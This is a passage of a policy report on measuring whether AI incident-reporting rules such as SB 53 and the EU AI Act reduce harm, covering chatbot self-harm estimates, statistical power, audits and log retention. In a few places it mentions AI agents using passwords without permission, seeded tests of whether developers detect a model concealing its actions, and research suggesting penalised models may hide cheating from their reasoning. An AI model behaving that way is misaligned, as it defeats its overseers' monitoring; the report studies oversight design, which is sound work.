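Surveys can measure use without the provider's help. Mengesha and colleagues cite one in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. Harm is much harder to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A survey of 10,000 weekly users would therefore reach about 15 of them. Asking about the past year would find more,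 but respondents would have to remember what the chatbot told them and be willing to report it. Publicity about a new rule could change that willingness.

Hospital records of self-harm don't pass through AI companies, but chatbots are only one influence on self-harm. If bad chatbot responses contributed to 2% of cases and a rule prevented half of those, the total would fall by 1%, which an evaluator could hardly distinguish from other changes. Emergency doctors could ask patients about chatbots, but they would probably ask more often as the subject became better known, so the share of chatbot-related cases that get recorded (p) would rise.

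The remaining source is the rates that providers publish. These are the most detailed, and the regulated company has the most control over them.

### Recomputing the self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, mostly from OpenAI's figures. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed 18% were American, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, then multiplied by the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

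| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.00 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55". The correct calculation is 1.67 divided by 3, or 0.56, so the rate fell by 44%. The slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

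The yearly totals hide a sharp reversal, however. Filling in the months between the published user numbers reproduces the 33%. It also implies about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 125,000 in December 2025. On the paper's own assumptions, the monthly number was back where it started by the end of 2025. (The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.)

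Comparing yearly totals would mislead an evaluator of any rule that began in January 2026. If nothing had changed after December 2025, there would have been about 1.5 million harmful conversations in 2026, 62% fewer than in 2025. The evaluator would have credited the rule with an improvement that was complete before the rule began.

### How far to trust one company's figures

The 0.15% is one company's estimate from October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every chatbot in every week of both years. The threefold rise in relevant conversations therefore reflects only growth in users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, the true rise was larger. An error in the 0.15% would change both totals but not the share with an undesired response, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

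This also affects the paper's 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. The paper's model treats errors in the estimates of harm and use as independent, although both estimates start from the same user numbers. Many errors in those numbers would cancel, so uncertainty about them threatens the conclusion less than the model implies. The conclusion is most vulnerable to errors in OpenAI's data on how its models respond.

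In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91%, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures are close to the 92% and 80% in the estimate. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so the 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

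The percentage change could still be about right if the test exaggerates every model's errors by the same factor. There is some support for this, since errors on the test fell by 61% between the two versions of GPT-5 and OpenAI estimates a 65% fall in real conversations.

The estimate implies that undesired responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the earlier model, and the updated GPT-5, but clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI found a fall of only 52%. If 52% is right, and the whole fall happened in August, the share of undesired responses for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. The number of harmful conversations would have more than doubled, from 2.4 million to 5.1 million. The rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

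Test selection can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that OpenAI built its new mental-health tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. If two models each fail in one conversation out of ten, but their failures are unrelated, a test made entirely of the old model's failures will show the old model failing every time and the new one failing a tenth of the time, although neither is safer. If OpenAI built the self-harm test in a similar way, part of the measured improvement could come from the choice of test cases. The figure for real conversations avoids this problem, but nobody outside the company can check it.

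Scoring individual responses can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. One was the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had talked with a chatbot persona for months. The researchers point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold.

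### Why the estimate does not evaluate a rule

In the estimate, the assumed share of undesired responses dropped from 60% to 20% in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The drop is the difference between two models' test scores, but it could easily be credited to Article 55, which began to apply the same month. An interrupted time series would show a large improvement just as the article took effect. California's SB 53 is a less plausible explanation because it took effect after the period the estimate covers.

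The EU's duty might have influenced how OpenAI developed GPT-5, but the company had other reasons to improve, including lawsuits and press coverage of suicides. In September 2025 it announced it would route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and make further changes within 120 days, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. Comparing users inside and outside the EU would not help much either, because ChatGPT's default model changed for both groups.

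Outside clinicians could grade a random sample of real conversations every few months, without knowing the dates or the model versions. That would give a much better estimate of whether chatbots had become safer, but it would not show that a rule was the reason.

### Too few incidents at frontier developers

The American state laws will probably produce very few incident reports. California said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

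Suppose, generously, that developers would report six incidents in an average year without any improvement in safety. If incidents occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution:

Pr(k incidents) = e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ / k!

With an average of six incidents a year, the chance of a year with none or one is 1.7%, and the chance of two or fewer is 6.2%. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only for a fall, would therefore count a year as evidence of improvement only if it had at most one incident. If a rule halved the average to three, the chance of none or one would be e⁻³ × (1 + 3), or 20%, so the test would fail to detect the improvement four times out of five.

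Even this assumes the evaluator knows the long-run average. If the only baseline is the count from one earlier year, the chance of detecting a halving drops to about 15%. With a known average, the evaluator would need about three and a half years of data for an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

Fuller reporting makes the problem worse. If ten incidents occur each year and developers report 60% of them, the expected count is six reports. A rule that halved the incidents and made reporting complete would lower the expected count only to five, and the test would detect the improvement about 4% of the time.

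*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends collecting over 500 incidents to test whether greater automation causes more harm. That would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference, but at six incidents a year it would take more than 80 years.

### Too few firms near the thresholds

A regression discontinuity design compares firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it, on the assumption that they are otherwise similar. SB 53 seems suited to this design because it has two thresholds. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its most demanding duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the National Law Review explains.

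But the design needs firms close to the revenue threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under the law, and Google, Meta and Microsoft each earn hundreds of times the threshold. Even if there were two firms just above the threshold and two just below, chance alone would give the two above it the better safety records one time in six.

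A lower revenue threshold would not have helped much. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes that version, identifies only two developers known to meet both conditions, OpenAI and xAI.

The revenue threshold is also the wrong one for studying incident reports, because frontier developers below it must report incidents too. The duty to report starts at the computing threshold, so a comparison across that threshold would lack the state's incident count for developers below it.

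### What evaluators can measure at frontier developers

Evaluators can learn more from events that are too minor to report but common enough to count, such as an AI agent using a password without permission. Suppose auditors search a random sample of 50,000 agent runs and find 100 such events, of which the developer's own monitoring had flagged 40. The event rate is then 2 per 1,000 runs, and the detection rate is 40%. If a later audit of the same size finds that monitoring flagged 60 out of 100, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the audit measures both how often events happen and how often monitoring catches them, it can distinguish a change in one from a change in the other, but only for minor events. Applying the result to dangerous events requires assuming that a developer that catches more of the minor ones also catches more of the dangerous ones.

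Seeded tests measure detection more cheaply. An evaluator could plant harmless records in a developer's logs that show a model concealing its actions, then count how many the developer flags. With 200 planted cases a year, the evaluator would have about an 87% chance of noticing if the developer's detection rate rose from 50% to 65%, compared with a 20% chance of noticing if yearly incidents fell from six to three. However, real deception may be subtler than anything the evaluator can plant.

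Evaluators can also learn from the delay between an incident and its report if they measure the time before and after discovery separately. A developer that takes 200 days to discover an incident and another 10 to report it has met California's 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery. Average delays can mislead because recent incidents with long delays are not on record yet, so delays seem to be getting shorter even when they are not. A better measure for comparison is the share of audited events that the developer had discovered within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

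Srivastava and Sah recommend recording near misses, which are failures stopped before they take effect. Without these records, an evaluator can't tell whether harm fell because systems failed less often or because safeguards caught more failures. If safeguards stop 150 of 200 failures one year and 180 of 200 the next, the share stopped rises from 75% to 90%. But a more sensitive monitor could raise the first year's share to 88% by recording another 200 trivial blocked attempts, without making anything safer. The definition of a near miss therefore has to stay fixed.

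Individual cases may offer the best evidence that reporting prevents harm. An evaluator would start from a report, find out whom the authority warned, and check whether another developer then found and fixed the same weakness. Dated internal records could show whether that developer knew about the weakness before the warning. The Hugging Face breach would be a poor test because the companies announced it themselves, so other developers did not need a warning from the state. Several well-documented fixes would be good evidence that a rule was useful, though they would not show how much it reduced harm.

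### When the models change faster than the rules

Developers release new models every few months, so a rule will often take effect close to a model release, as happened in August 2025. Recording the model version with each incident helps separate the effects of the two. Suppose an old version responds badly in 10% of conversations and a new one in 4%, and three quarters of users switch. The overall rate falls to 5.5% although neither version has changed. Comparing the same version before and after the rule would remove the effect of the switch, but it would also miss any benefit from the rule's influence on how the developer built the new version. The evaluator should therefore calculate both the overall change and the change within each version.

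The state laws also lack a control group, because they largely cover the same developers, which generally offer the same models in every state. If a developer responds to New York's law by making its model safer, Texans get the safer model too, so a comparison of the two states would not show the improvement, even with millions of users in each.

Rapid growth in AI capabilities and use can hide a rule's benefits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, predicts that incidents in which models exploit software flaws or gain unauthorised access will become more frequent as AI improves, so a rule could prevent many incidents while the total still rises. Dividing the total by the number of users or conversations corrects for only part of this growth, because an agent that works alone for a day can do far more than a chatbot that answers one question. If incidents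 per task double while the number of actions per task grows tenfold, the rate per action falls by 80%. Evaluators can use the rate per action to judge how reliable the agent is and the rate per task to judge how risky it is to give it a task.

Automated monitoring can change p overnight. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's safety classifier, a program that flags dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious content was, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. When events are rare, a small adjustment can greatly change the count. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and a classifier flags 80% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, for a total of about 2,200 people. If it instead flags 0.2% of everyone else, the total rises to about 3,200, a 45% increase with no change in the number at risk. Running the old and new classifiers on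 the same conversations for a while would show the size of the jump.

Governments also choose when to act. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules amid alarm over rogue AI incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). If incidents later fall, the drop might partly be a return to normal, as in Connecticut. By November, the state had announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Each new measure shortens the period in which evaluators can study SB 53 alone.

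### Designs and likely verdicts

| Rule | Design | Main assumption | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules for hiring and credit | Fictitious applications and lenders' files, in the EU and elsewhere, before and after December 2027 | Trends would have been parallel, and customers elsewhere do not get the same fixes | Could detect a large effect of the whole package, but not the effect of reporting alone |
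| EU high-risk rules for medical devices | Repeated review of patients' notes, in the EU and elsewhere, before and after August 2028 | As above, and reviewers' standards stay the same | Could detect a large effect, probably from the safety requirements |
| EU Article 55, applied to chatbots | Outside grading of randomly sampled conversations, with surveys and health records as checks | Graders' standards stay the same, and providers give access to a fair sample | Can show whether responses improved, but probably not whether the rule was the reason |
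| California, New York and Illinois laws, judged by incident counts | Comparison of yearly totals | The earlier average is known, and p does not change | No useful verdict for years |
| The same state laws, judged by detection and fixes | Audits, seeded tests, time to discovery and tracing of individual reports | Minor and planted events are a fair guide to serious ones | Can show whether detection improved and whether particular reports led to fixes, but not the change in total harm |

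## What should an AI reporting rule contain so that its effect can be measured?

An evaluator can't recover last year's usage figures if nobody had to keep them, or search logs that a developer has deleted. Legislators can prevent most of these losses with a few additional provisions, which are much easier to include before a rule takes effect than to add afterwards.

### What existing proposals provide for

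People who propose AI incident reporting expect many incidents to go unreported. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work better when companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, or when the law protects those who report. They recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and starting with a narrow definition of an incident that the agency reviews periodically.

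That review would consider which events people should report, not whether reporting reduces harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that incident reporting is no substitute for randomised trials or large studies, but their principles for designing a reporting system include neither. They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested a model enough before release and published a summary of the results. This would make evaluation harder, because the developer's incidents would disappear from the count whether or not the testing had prevented any.

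*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a similar mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reports. It uses records from New York hospitals to illustrate how much voluntary systems miss. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of that gap is probably because the voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

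Dixon and Frase also credit New York's data with helping to prevent operations on the wrong patient or body part. The state used the data to write new protocols, and recorded cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. But the protocols date from 2001, so both figures come from after the change. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall at least this large about one time in seven. For AI, Dixon and Frase recommend regular checks of how well the system records incidents, which would help evaluators estimate p but not h.

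Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* does not include a full cost-benefit analysis, and it acknowledges that other policies might achieve the same goals better. As evidence that mandates can reduce harm, it cites Kesari's estimate that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1%. However, the number of complaints may itself depend on who receives a breach notice.

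### Before penalties begin

A rule could require companies to report confidentially for a year before any penalties apply. Evaluators would then have a count from before enforcement that used the same form and definition as later counts. They would still need audits in both years to tell whether a change in the count came from a change in harm or a change in reporting.

Safety campaigners would probably object to a year without penalties. Companies would worry about lawsuits, so confidentiality would have to apply in court as well as in the press. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. A company might also over-report during the baseline year to make later years look better, which is another reason to audit from the start.

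Phased start dates help estimate what would have happened without the rule. A regulator could randomly assign companies to start in January or July, then compare harm in the two groups using records from outside the reporting system. The companies that started first would complain about costs their competitors had avoided, and people harmed by the other companies' products could reasonably object to the delay in their protection.

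A lottery for audits or training would be easier to defend because every company would have the same legal duty throughout. It would measure the effect of additional enforcement rather than that of the whole rule. Either kind of lottery needs many companies, so neither would work for frontier developers.

Publishing an evaluation plan in advance stops evaluators from choosing the most convenient result, though it doesn't supply missing data. Mengesha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. An evaluator who could choose among four outcomes and three baselines would have twelve possible comparisons. If these were independent and the rule had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

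The plan should also state what the regulator expects to happen. If the regulator expects the count to rise in the first year as reporting improves, it should say so before anyone has seen the figures. Officials could amend the plan if AI changes too quickly for them to commit to one measure, as long as they published each change and the reason for it before seeing the results it affected.

### Usage figures, nil reports and changes of definition

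To measure exposure, E, a rule could require developers to report the number of conversations and agent runs each month for each version of a model. Little of this information is public now. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which developers scored 15% on average for transparency about how people use their models and the effects of that use.

Companies may object that usage figures are trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that the government can receive more sensitive figures in confidence if it keeps them secure. Developers who let anyone download their models often can't see how much their models are used, so the paper suggests collecting figures from the companies that host them. In the United States, companies could also argue that a disclosure duty violates their freedom of speech. Courts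 are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, which describes a count of conversations better than a company's opinion of its own risks.

If a company sends no reports for three months, it may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for any. A nil report is a signed statement that the company checked and found nothing. It gives somebody a reason to check before signing, though it doesn't prove that nothing happened. NHTSA dropped monthly nil reports for vehicles to reduce paperwork, but quarterly statements under SB 53 would add little. If the law covers five to eight companies, they would file 20 to 32 statements a year, and each could go on the same form as the usage figures.

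When a definition changes, companies should count incidents under both the old and new versions for a year. Suppose 40 incidents meet the old definition that year and 70 meet the new one. If 77 meet the new definition the following year, the comparable increase is 10%. Comparing 77 with the old count of 40 would give an increase of 93%. Legislators should expect to need this provision, since California has already widened its data-breach notification law several times.

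If a rule widens the definition of a reportable incident, companies need only mark which incidents the old definition would have covered. If it narrows the definition, they have to keep reporting, for a year, some events that the legislature has decided no longer matter. Companies that lobbied for the narrower definition would object, and a regulator could compromise by requiring the additional reports from only a random sample of companies.

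### How was each incident found?

Requiring each report to include how the incident was found helps an evaluator see where an increase came from. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 160 because incidents found by companies' own monitoring rose from 40 to 100, while those found by outsiders stayed at 60. More harm would normally have increased both numbers, so better monitoring is the more likely explanation. Harm could still have risen, though, if companies found problems sooner and fixed some of them before outsiders noticed.

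*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database. It used automated text analysis and the database's own fields to look for signs that companies had followed provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework. Internal monitoring had found only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases had revealed the other 456.

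Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Mumtaz and colleagues classified 87.5% of the incidents found internally as at least partly compliant with it, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective step a company can take, and project that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85%. They caution that the association may not be causal.

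Much of the gap follows from how the paper measured compliance. One of its two indicators for Article 72 was how an incident was detected. A company whose monitoring found an incident must have had some monitoring, so we should expect most of these cases to count as compliant. The paper's statistical test makes chance a very unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't correct for this overlap. The gap was much smaller for the American framework (95.8% against 58.1%), most of whose indicators concern other matters, such as whether the company withdrew the system.

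The database also contains only incidents that became public. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that it probably leaves out many that companies found and resolved privately, and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. If companies found 400 of 1,000 incidents, and 6% of those 400 became public along with 76% of the other 600, the database would contain 24 incidents that companies had found and 456 that they hadn't. Companies would have found 40% of all incidents but only 5% of those in the database.

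A mandatory incident report should ask for every route by which people found the incident, with dates. The answers would cover some of the cases that never become public, and the overlap between routes can help estimate how many incidents everyone missed. This would add only one question to the form. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for general-purpose models already asks for the date of detection. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Dixon and Frase's proposal, has since proposed standard contents for mandatory reports, and this question would fit easily among them. Companies might be reluctant to admit that a journalist found a problem first, and some may claim the discovery for themselves, but auditors could check the dates.

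### Audits of logs and access for researchers

Random audits are the most direct way to estimate p, but they require companies to keep suitable records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what agents did, system documentation and information about the tools the agents used, and give these on request to investigators of known incidents. An audit needs the same records for randomly chosen runs in which nobody has noticed anything wrong.

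The logs should cover an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. Auditors who relied on the reasoning would then find fewer incidents even if the models cheated just as often.

Users can reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations. Removing names isn't always enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. Auditors could reduce the privacy risk by working on the company's own computers and taking away only the totals, though they would still see some private material.

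Companies may respond to audits by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms that fear lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A rule could require companies to keep specified logs for a fixed period, and penalise them for missing logs but not for unreported incidents that an audit finds. The regulator would also need money. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone. Charging developers for audits would solve part of the funding problem, provided the regulator chose the auditors.

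Outside researchers could check the regulator's estimates and find incidents that companies had missed. To protect privacy, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends reports without narrative text, with categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of cases. That is sensible for a large system but would leave California with almost nothing to publish. If the state received six reports and required at least five in each category, it could publish at most one category. California could instead let vetted researchers read the full reports in a secure setting, though the law would probably have to allow this explicitly.

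Researchers also need permission to test the systems. Bommasani and colleagues explain that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, and that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection for such research. Developers worry that publishing a weakness will help attackers. Researchers could reduce that risk by giving the affected companies time to fix the weakness before publishing it.

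### Should anyone count the reports?

Many safety specialists would object to using reports to measure a rule's effect. They think reporting systems exist to help people learn from mistakes, and that using reports to judge anyone makes people less willing to file them. Vincent argued this about hospitals. Wei and Heim found few systems in other industries that succeed at both learning and holding companies accountable, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs.

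Their leading example of a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power over airlines and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. If officials began ranking airlines by their number of reports, pilots and mechanics might well stop sending them.

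The model has not always worked elsewhere. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would suit AI, where developers compete fiercely, share little technical information and have almost no unionised staff. If developers would never have volunteered the information, audits can't make them much less candid.

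An AI reporting rule should separate learning from measurement. For learning, a body with no power to punish could collect voluntary accounts of mistakes and near misses, and the regulator would not treat their number as a measure of safety. For measurement, the regulator would estimate rates of harm and reporting from random audits and compulsory usage figures. Those estimates would remain reliable even if voluntary reports doubled after a publicity campaign or stopped altogether.

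Aviation offers some support for this arrangement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that the AI Act could borrow from an EU aviation regulation, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and non-punitive treatment of people who report. The regulation is evidence that mandatory reporting can coexist with protection for people who report, but not that the number of reports rises and falls with the amount of harm. Researchers can still estimate what share of events gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the American regulator's reporting systems.

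The separation can't be complete, because an auditor who discovers an imminent danger has to tell somebody. The law should specify exactly when auditors must do so. It should also specify that a voluntary report doesn't satisfy the mandatory duty, or companies will send their worst incidents to whichever office can't punish them. Removing names makes it hard to tell whether both offices received reports of the same incident, but an independent body could match the reports before deleting the names.

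Small companies also object that even a short form is a burden for a firm with no compliance staff. Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad duties can discourage participation or flood a regulator with poor data. They recommend requiring reports of only a few severe kinds of incident at first and leaving the rest voluntary. This would probably improve compliance, but companies could choose not to report the common, minor events that evaluators most need to know about.

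Randomly sampling small providers would reduce the reporting burden while still letting the regulator estimate totals for the whole group. If there were 2,000 small providers, the regulator could choose 100 at random each year to supply usage figures and undergo an audit. Each company would be chosen about once every twenty years on average.

### A minimal package for SB 53 and Article 73

California has missed the chance to collect reports from before SB 53 took effect, and it has too few frontier developers for a lottery. It could still order developers to preserve any remaining logs from 2025, so that auditors could estimate how often minor incidents occurred before the law. The EU has about a year before its high-risk rules start to matter in practice.

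| Provision | SB 53 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Audit of surviving logs from 2025 | Confidential reports during 2027, with audits |
| Usage figures and nil reports | Quarterly from every covered developer, including internal use | Yearly from large providers and a random sample of small ones |
| Questions on the form | How and when each route found the incident, and whether any previous definition covered it | The same |
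| Audits | Yearly, using random agent runs and counting minor events | Yearly, with providers chosen by lot |
| Evaluation plan | Published before the first audit | Published before December 2027 |
| Access | Full reports for vetted researchers | The same |

If California can adopt only some of these measures, it should start with the usage figures, the discovery question and the audits. It should also publish how many reports it received as well as how many it reviewed, and keep receiving copies of reports, as New York will, if developers switch to a federal standard. The discovery question may need only a new form, but compulsory usage figures and audits would probably need legislation.

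Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform, which could make usage figures easier to obtain. Unless the EU amends the Act again, reporting during 2027 would have to be voluntary, and the providers that volunteered would probably be more careful than average. An evaluator should therefore compare each of these providers before and after December 2027, and leave out companies that began reporting only when they had to.
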